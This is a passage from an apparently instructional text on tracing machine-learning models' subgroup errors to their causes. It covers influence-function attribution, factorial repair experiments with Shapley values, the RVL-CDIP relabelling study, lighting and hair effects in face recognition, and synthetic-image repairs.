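A simpler approach is to count how often a failing group appears in the training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text-to-image models in *Failure Atlas*. They combined 758 objects, such as "dog", with 437 attributes, such as "jumping", and generated 25 images for each prompt they tried. Another AI model checked the images, and a prompt counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of its images passed. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they found 247,430 failing combinations, including 162 of the 758 objects on their own.

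They attribute a failure to scarcity if the combination's share of the training data is below $\alpha$ times the average share for combinations with the same number of attributes. They estimated the shares from a million training examples. Many of the failing objects were uncommon, but some fairly common ones, such as "badminton" and "sensor", failed too. They suggest poor data quality, the difficulty of the task, the training procedure or the architecture as possible reasons. They also caution that more data may not fully fix a failure attributed to scarcity.

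The rule would be easy to apply to a classifier, but it needs a comparison with groups that don't fail. When a few groups are very common, most groups fall below the average. If one group appears 91 times and nine others appear once each, the average is 10, and nine of the ten groups count as scarce at $\alpha = 1$. Finding 80% of failing groups below the threshold is therefore good evidence that scarcity is the cause only if far fewer than 80% of successful groups are below it too.

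### Do the estimates match retraining?

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate both conditions. Developers can add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, but this changes what the formula estimates. The effect of removing one example is also hard to measure directly, because it depends heavily on randomness in retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) argued that influence functions are fragile in deep learning, and they and others found large gaps between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining.

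Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that practical influence estimates approximate how the trained model changes when an example gets less weight but a penalty keeps the parameters and outputs close to their current values. On this view, that change differs from the effect of retraining, so an estimate can describe the existing model well without predicting how a newly trained one would behave, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to relabel a group.

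Estimates for whole groups of examples can be more useful. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh and colleagues treated all the examples from one crowdworker as a group. The estimated influence of a worker's examples correlated strongly with the actual effect of removing them. Workers tended to help the model on some genres of text and harm it on others, and the number of examples a worker contributed did not strongly predict the influence of those examples. This analysis could help trace a failing group to one annotator, although the estimates can rank workers well and still be far off on the size of each effect.

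Another response is to estimate the effects of training examples by retraining. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, require training many models on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear formula for each test case that predicts a model's output from which training examples were in its subset. This avoids the Hessian but takes a great deal of computing. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, takes much less computing because it compresses the models' gradients with random projections.

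### When the influential examples are alike

The standard estimate for a group adds up the influences of its members, which goes wrong when they are similar. If two training images are near-duplicates, removing either one changes little because the other remains, while removing both may change a lot. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for such interactions. If $d$ is the estimated shift in the parameters when the group is removed, the estimated change in test loss is

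$$g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top C\,d$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the test loss and $C$ its curvature. The first part is the standard estimate. Because $d$ adds up the shifts from all the members, the second part contains a product for every pair of them. In the example with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 gives $d = -6/4 = -1.5$, so the new term is $1.5^2/2 = 1.125$. It changes the estimate for removing the 10 from $-3$ to $-1.875$, much closer to the true $-2$.

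The team built groups of similar examples, removed each group, retrained the model from scratch and compared the actual changes in test loss with the estimates. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation for the standard estimate ranged from strong to nearly zero. TRAK and TracIn, a method that follows gradients during training, did about as well as the standard estimate when their scores were summed over each group. The interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six cases, with an increase of up to 0.67. The test is relevant to error slices because images from one scanner or of one disease subtype are also likely to be similar.

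Choi and colleagues improved group estimates by splitting each group into two clusters and adjusting the weight of each cluster's effect. For a simple classifier of dogs and fish, a single adjusted weight for the whole group beat the standard estimate and explained 0.891 of the variation ($R^2$). Separate weights for the two clusters raised this to 0.945. But they used random groups and compared the estimates with the penalised change that Bae and colleagues described, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts retraining.

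Methods such as SOURCE and TracIn use information from the course of training rather than only the final parameters. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), these methods introduce errors when their formulas don't match the optimiser, batches or learning-rate schedule of the real run. Some error from rounding and hardware randomness is generally unavoidable.

Even an accurate influence score doesn't show which feature of an example matters. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with small language models. They trained one model on the full text and another on the text without any sentence containing a certain grammatical construction or fact, and checked that only the first had learned it. They then tested whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the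 construction or fact. Similarly, if a classifier fails on X-rays without chest drains, the top-ranked training images might share only the patient's position or the make of scanner with the failing images.

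## Repairing one defect at a time and retraining

Influence scores only estimate how a model would change if its training data were different. In a repair experiment, the developer changes the data, retrains the model and measures the group's error again. This is the most direct test of a suspected cause, because explanations that fit the existing records equally well usually predict different results after a repair.

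A lower error rate doesn't prove that the repair removed the cause. Extra data can compensate for a weakness of the model, as it did with the FairFace photographs, and it can help a group for reasons unrelated to that group.

### What to compare a repair with

The test set needs correct labels that stay the same throughout the experiment. When 15% of a group's test labels are wrong, a true error rate of 5% is measured as 18.5%, so a developer who relabels the training and test sets together could see the measured error fall to 5% even if retraining achieved nothing. The test images can change when the repair is to image quality, because a better scanner helps most if it is also used on the test patients, but the patients and their labels should stay fixed.

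The developer should also train several models before and after the repair, each with a different random seed. In the speech recognition experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, changing only the seed moved the error rate for Black speakers by up to 4.68 points, more than many repairs achieve.

Adding data from one group also enlarges the training set, so the effect should be compared with that of adding the same amount of data from other groups. If 1,000 more images of a group cut that group's error by 5 points, and 1,000 more images of other patients cut the same error by 3, only 2 points are specific to the group's data. Allocation experiments avoid this problem by keeping the size of the training set fixed.

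Relabelling needs a similar comparison. If correcting 300 labels in the group helps that group no more than correcting 300 labels elsewhere, the problem is noise in the dataset as a whole. This can happen when the model can't distinguish the groups and applies one blended rule to everyone.

### Three repairs in every combination

Suppose a model is wrong on 24% of a group, and the developer suspects wrong labels, poor inputs and imbalance. Each of the three can be repaired or left alone, which gives eight combinations. Retraining and testing the model on all eight is called a full factorial design.

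| Repairs made | Group's error | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | – |
| Labels | 18% | 6 |
| Inputs | 16% | 8 |
| Balance | 20% | 4 |
| Labels and inputs | 12% | 12 |
| Labels and balance | 15% | 9 |
| Inputs and balance | 13% | 11 |
| All three | 10% | 14 |

The improvements from the single repairs add up to 18 points, but all three repairs together achieve only 14. The difference comes from interactions between repairs, where the joint effect of two repairs differs from the sum of their separate effects. Repairing labels and inputs together achieves 12 points instead of 14, an interaction of −2. The other two pairs each have an interaction of −1. The three interactions total −4, which accounts for the whole difference.

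Negative interactions arise when either of two repairs would correct the same mistake. A model might recognise a faint lesion once its training labels are right, or once the image is sharper, and then the second repair has nothing left to fix. These numbers of errors per 100 cases would produce the whole table:

| What would correct the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| Only relabelling | 3 |
| Only better inputs | 5 |
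| Only better balance | 2 |
| Relabelling or better inputs | 2 |
| Relabelling or better balance | 1 |
| Better inputs or better balance | 1 |
| None of the three | 10 |

Interactions can also be positive. If a disease is both rare and often mislabelled, neither repair may achieve much without the other.

Because of the overlap, a repair's effect depends on when it is made. Relabelling removes 6 points if it comes first but only 3 if it comes last. Shapley values divide the total improvement among the repairs by averaging each repair's effect over all six possible orders.

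| Repair | Made first | Made second | Made last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 6 | 4 or 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Inputs | 8 | 6 or 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Balance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |

The three values add up to 14 points and leave a 10% error unexplained. The remaining error could come from Bayes error, a weakness in the model, an incomplete repair or an unsuspected defect. Tests that vary the model while keeping the data fixed can narrow down the cause.

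Shapley values divide credit among repairs but don't predict what a repair will achieve. A clinic that can afford only one repair should look at the "made first" column and the cost of each repair.

Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because each is calculated from four error rates. If each rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, which is as large as the biggest interaction in this example. Averaging each rate over 16 seeds reduces the interaction's standard deviation to 0.5 points.

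A developer can save time by training only half of the combinations, such as the three single repairs and the joint one. Error then averages 14% in the two runs with corrected labels (18% and 10%) and 18% in the two without (16% and 20%), so the estimated benefit of correcting labels is 4 percentage points. The estimates for inputs and balance are 6 and 2 points. These estimates rank the repairs correctly but are too low, because four runs aren't enough to separate a repair's own effect from the interaction between the other two.

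### Relabelling 400,000 documents

In October 2026, Larson and Leach reported an unusually thorough set of repair experiments on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents. Seven student volunteers had spent about two years checking every page. They judged the labels wrong on roughly 10.5% of pages. About half of those pages fitted none of the 16 categories, most of the others belonged in a different category, and the rest fitted more than one.

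The labeling errors were consistent. Of the pages that reviewers moved out of "letter", 84% were memos, and of those they moved out of "invoice", 87% were budgets. Models learn such consistent errors, so confident learning found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels in the test set, depending on which model supplied the predictions. Among letters, it found an average of 12.3%.

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models, including 11 neural networks with three seeds each. They also corrected the test labels without retraining, which separates the effect of label corrections on the score from their effect on the model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

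| Model | What it reads | Original labels | Corrected test labels | Corrected test and training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image | 89.3 | 90.2 | 92.8 |
| DiT | Image | 92.8 | 93.1 | 95.9 |
| BERT | Text | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, layout and image | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.5 |

Correcting the test labels slightly lowered the score of LayoutLMv3, the best of the retrained models. The model had learned the labelling mistakes so well that it gave the old label on 75.8% of the relabelled test pages and the corrected one on only 15.7%. Retraining on corrected labels then raised its accuracy by almost 3 points.

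Only the last two columns use the same test pages and labels, so the difference between them is the cleanest measure of the repair. In that step, the team relabelled pages and also dropped those with no single clear category, which shrank the training set from 320,000 pages to 296,605.

### The handwritten pages

The largest effect on a single category appeared on documents from other sources. Larson and Leach had collected 1,002 pages in 12 of the same categories. Most were newer, and many had never been on paper. Correcting the training labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on these pages from 83.7% to 97.2%.

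Almost all of the gain came from 176 handwritten pages. The three LayoutLMv3 models trained on the original labels recognised between 16% and 31% of them and misclassified most of the others as letters, memos, presentations or scientific reports. The models trained on corrected labels recognised 93%.

The identification codes that lawyers had stamped on about 92% of the RVL-CDIP pages could also have caused the failure. Nearly all the codes on handwritten pages begin with 5, so a model could have learned to recognise handwriting by its code, which would not work on new documents. But erasing the codes from the training pages while keeping the original labels raised accuracy on the new pages only to 85.6%, so the wrong labels explain most of the failure. Reviewers had moved nearly 1,800 pages from other categories into "handwritten", including 449 labelled as scientific reports and 370 labelled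 as budgets.

This error slice was nearly invisible on the original benchmark, where LayoutLMv3 gained only 2.7 points from the same repair.

### Wrong labels and badly read text

RVL-CDIP contains only images, so models that use text need software to read the pages. Larson and Leach trained the same models on the output of two such programs, the free Tesseract and Amazon's commercial Textract, each with the original and the corrected labels. This was a small factorial experiment on an input defect and a label defect. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

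| Model | Tesseract, original labels | Textract, original labels | Tesseract, corrected labels | Textract, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on word counts | 81.96 | 90.23 | 86.21 | 94.07 |
| BERT | 86.66 | 92.54 | 90.23 | 95.97 |
| RoBERTa | 86.50 | 92.47 | 90.38 | 95.97 |
| LayoutLM | 89.39 | 93.50 | 92.43 | 96.99 |

With the original labels, switching to Textract raised accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. The gain was largest for the linear model, which can't use context to recover a garbled word. By comparison, published accuracies for successive versions of LayoutLM differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points, so a careless choice of OCR software can lose more accuracy than several years of work on models has added.

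Each repair helped about as much whether or not the other had been made. For BERT, better labels alone added 3.57 points and better text alone added 5.88, which sum to 9.45, and making both repairs added 9.31. For the other models, correcting the labels changed the gain from Textract by less than half a point, increasing it for LayoutLM and reducing it for the rest.

The word overlap between the two programs' readings was 89% for a typical résumé, 45% for a typical invoice and 9% for a typical handwritten page. This suggests that badly read text is a low-quality input that affects some document categories far more than others. The figures don't show how many words either program got wrong, because nobody has a correct transcription of the whole collection.

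### Repairs that changed each other's effect

Larson and Leach also combined label correction with two other repairs: erasing the identification codes from the training and test pages, and removing test pages that had a near-copy in the training set. The table gives the change in accuracy in points.

| Model | Labels alone | Codes alone | Duplicates alone | Sum | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
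| AlexNet | +3.5 | −0.8 | −3.5 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| DiT | +3.2 | −0.6 | −2.3 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| BERT | +3.3 | −0.9 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| LayoutLM | +3.3 | −0.8 | −2.4 | +0.1 | +1.8 |

Erasing codes and removing duplicates lower the score because they take away an unfair advantage. Across the 13 models, the three repairs together raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points, 1.2 to 1.8 points more than the sum of their separate effects. These interactions have the opposite sign from those in the invented example.

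The largest was between labels and duplicates, at 0.9 to 1.4 points. Test pages without a near-copy had more wrong or doubtful labels than the others (13.1% against 9.4%), so part of the accuracy models lost on these pages was due to bad labels.

The interaction between labels and codes was smaller, at 0.1 to 0.8 points. When the team erased the codes from the test pages only, image models trained on the original labels lost 3.1 to 4.8 points, while those trained on corrected labels lost 0.5 to 1.5. Most of the loss was on pages without a single clear category, where it reached 11.6 to 18.3 points. The content of such a page gives little support to its recorded label, but a model can still predict that label from the code, because pages with neighbouring codes often have the same label. The models' use of the codes was therefore mostly a way of reproducing wrong labels rather than a separate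 spurious correlation.

Erasing a code could also have made pages harder to read. To check this, the team tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP and so couldn't have learned its codes. Nearly all of them did slightly better without the codes. The exception was an image model whose accuracy on file folders fell from 79.9% to 69.4%. On many folder covers the code is one of the few printed marks, so erasing it leaves an almost blank page.

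The team removed the duplicates only from the test set and didn't retrain any model on a deduplicated training set. Some of the models, including LayoutLMv3, had also been pretrained on the archive that the benchmark's pages came from.

### Face recognition by elimination

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews experiments by teams at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame that tested possible reasons why face recognition works less well for women. Women tend to have more false matches between different people than men do, and more false non-matches between photographs of the same person. Most of the tests used the ArcFace model and MORPH, a collection of mugshots with plain grey backgrounds.

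A shortage of women in the training data seemed the most obvious cause. Albiero and colleagues trained networks on sets of photographs that were the same size but had different shares of women. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Women in training set | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 99.81 | 97.88 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 99.78 | 98.58 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 99.72 | 98.44 |
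| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 99.43 | 98.85 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | 94.79 | 98.35 |

Training on equal numbers of men and women left an accuracy gap between them of 1.8 points for white people and 1.3 points for Black people. The review concludes that nothing supports the idea that balanced training equalises accuracy. The mix still matters, since the gap for white people shrinks from 4.6 points when the training data includes no women to 1.0 when it is 75% women.

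Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether darker skin explains the higher rate of false matches among Black people. For pairs of different Black men, they compared the skin tones in pairs similar enough to risk a false match against those in pairs of average similarity. If darker skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the risky pairs, but the two sets had almost the same mix of skin tones. The researchers did not alter the photographs, and hardly any of the men had skin in the two lightest of the six categories, so the test provides little evidence about differences across the whole range.

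Face shape didn't explain the gap between the sexes either. The gap didn't noticeably change when the researchers compared wider faces with narrower ones, evened out the variation in face height between men and women, or matched 464 photographs of each sex on the ratio of width to height.

Hair covers more of the face in the average photograph of a woman than of a man, which leaves a face recognition model less to work with. Albiero and colleagues masked every photograph to the same central region and paired each woman's photograph with a man's in which nearly the same parts of the face were visible. For Black and white people, women's false non-match rate became as low as men's or slightly lower, and for Asian people the gap narrowed. The model had trained mostly on men and was the same throughout, so women's extra missed matches came largely from information missing in the test images.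 The experiment equalises the information partly by discarding some from the men's photographs, so it identifies a cause but doesn't make women easier to recognise.

Women's higher false match rate remained. Albiero and colleagues found that ArcFace's representations of two different women are more alike than those of two different men, and the review takes this to mean that women's faces are inherently more similar. But this evidence is nearly circular, because a false match is a high similarity score between two different people, and the same model produced both the scores and the representations. Only about 27% of the people in the model's training set were women, so it may have learned fewer features that distinguish women from one another.

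### Lighting

Differences in brightness can also make photographs of some groups carry less information than those of others. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in the MORPH dataset. They found a brightness range in which faces show the most variation in brightness and models separate people best. About 60% of the photographs of white people fall within this range, but only 24% to 28% of those of Black people do. Photographs of Black people are more often too dark, and those of white people are more often too bright.

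The next table gives false matches per 100,000 pairs of different people for ArcFace and a commercial system. In the "extreme" pairs, the images of white people are very bright and the images of Black people are very dark.

| | ArcFace, medium brightness | ArcFace, extreme | Commercial, medium brightness | Commercial, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9.6 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| White women | 35.9 | 101.4 | 52.8 | 92.1 |
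| Black men | 37.4 | 46.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Black women | 327.3 | 518.8 | 26.3 | 28.5 |

Bad lighting raises the false match rate in all four groups, but it can't account for most of the differences between them. At medium brightness, ArcFace still has 34 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men. The medium category covers 70% of all photographs, so some differences in lighting remain within it. Stronger evidence is that, on the same photographs, the commercial system has only 2.7 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men, and fewer for Black men than for white men. Much of the gap must therefore depend on the model or its training data.

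A later study concerned pairs of photographs of the same person. On these, similarity scores tend to be lower for white women than for Black women, so white women are the group at a disadvantage. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, tried three ways of selecting pairs with comparable lighting:

| How the team selected pairs | Pairs per group | Reduction in the gap |
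|---|---|---|
| Both photographs about equally bright | 1,000 | 46.8% |
| At least one photograph with several peaks in its range of brightness | 3,000 | 57.6% |
| Similar distributions of brightness across the two groups | 1,000 | 30.6% |

Average similarity rose in both groups each time, so the gap didn't narrow at the expense of Black women. But Pangelinan and colleagues chose among existing photographs and didn't relight any. Two equally bright photographs of a person may also be alike in other ways, for example because they were taken closer together in time. At least two fifths of the gap remained. The team didn't retrain the model, so they didn't test the effect of its training data.

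### Experiments with images made to order

Selecting real photographs usually changes several things at once, whereas a program that draws images can change one and hold the rest constant. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, uses such images to separate coverage gaps from reliance on irrelevant factors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate images that vary factors such as lighting and viewing angle according to a factorial plan.
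2. Measure the model's loss on each image. For every factor, calculate the statistic $F$, which compares how much the loss varies between the factor's values with how much it varies within them.
3. If accuracy drops on values that were rare or absent in training, call the factor a coverage gap. Otherwise, if the loss depends significantly on a factor that should be irrelevant, call it a shortcut.
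4. For a coverage gap, add images with the missing values. For a shortcut, add pairs of images that differ only in the irrelevant factor. Then retrain.

Sarkar first planted both defects in 30,000 pictures of simple shapes. The horizontal position always revealed the shape, and the pictures showed only 5 of 40 possible rotations. The procedure classified both factors correctly. It also found that the loss depended significantly on size and vertical position. By the third step, these should count as shortcuts too, although nobody had planted them. In real data, where no one knows which defects are present, a developer couldn't tell these two from the planted shortcut.

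The repairs used 3,000 extra pictures each.

| Extra training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Chosen to fill the two gaps | 79.0% |
| The same, with a penalty for reacting to horizontal position | 75.1% |
| Drawn at random from a balanced collection | 82.4% |
| Drawn with all irrelevant factors varied at random | 85.1% |

The rise from 49.9% to 79.0% doesn't by itself confirm the diagnosis. A repair needs a comparison, and the last two rows show that pictures chosen without any diagnosis did better. That result doesn't refute the diagnosis, because those pictures also fill both gaps. They also came from a perfectly balanced collection, which few developers have. A stronger test would fill the gaps separately and together, as in the factorial example, and check whether each repair fixes only its own kind of error.

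In a second experiment, a network outlined objects in computer-generated scenes. The penalty for shortcuts cut the $F$ value for background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8, but the value for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network replaced one shortcut with another. The jump may exaggerate the problem, because $F$ is a ratio and a tiny but regular error could produce a large value. The repaired network's outlines overlapped the correct ones by 99.8%.

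The generator can also be faulty. When Sarkar built one that changed an object's size whenever it changed the object's style, the $F$ value for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the value for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. The change was visible because Sarkar had a perfect generator for comparison, which is rarely available for programs that produce realistic photographs.

### Editing real photographs

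*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from real images instead. It looks for groups that make up less than a set share of the data, such as 5%, and on which the model's accuracy is well below average. People with red hair would qualify if they made up 3% of the photographs and the model classified 60% of those correctly, compared with 85% overall.

An image generator then edits existing training photographs to show the rare attribute while keeping the outline of the original. For instance, it might turn a smiling person with black hair and no lipstick into a sad person with red hair and no lipstick. Generators often change more than they should, so a vision-language model checks whether each edited image has the intended attributes and still fits its label. The developer adds the images that pass this check to the training set and retrains the model.

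Xu and colleagues tested the method on lipstick detection in CelebA faces and on ten kinds of everyday objects. They report that it significantly reduced errors on the rare groups without causing new ones. One comparison method generates ordinary images of each class, which roughly controls for the effect of adding more images.

The method selects groups that are rare and have many errors, and it assumes that rarity causes the errors. A repair experiment should test that assumption, because such a group may also have wrong labels or blurred images. The team also measures success on the same validation images that it used to find the groups. A group whose error rate is high partly by chance will tend to show fewer errors after any retraining, so a fresh test set would give stronger evidence.

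### What a synthetic repair can prove

A developer can prove that a model's predictions depend on a factor by using a controlled generator to change that factor alone. If retraining with synthetic images of a group then lowers the model's error on real test images of that group, and retraining with the same number of unrelated synthetic images doesn't, the developer also knows that more examples of the group are enough to fix the problem.

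If adding synthetic images reduces a model's errors on a group, that still doesn't prove that a shortage of examples caused them. Suppose the group has 100 training images, 30 of them mislabelled. Adding 900 synthetic images with correct labels reduces the share of wrong labels from 30% to 3%, so the repair could work even if label noise was the whole problem. Relabelling the original 100 images and retraining without the synthetic ones would separate the two explanations.

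A failed repair is ambiguous as well, because the group may not have needed more examples or the synthetic ones may have been too unlike real images to help. Synthetic data also can't test the effect of lost information in real cases. A generator can turn an unreadable X-ray into a sharp one, but it has to make up the missing details, which may not match the patient's lungs.
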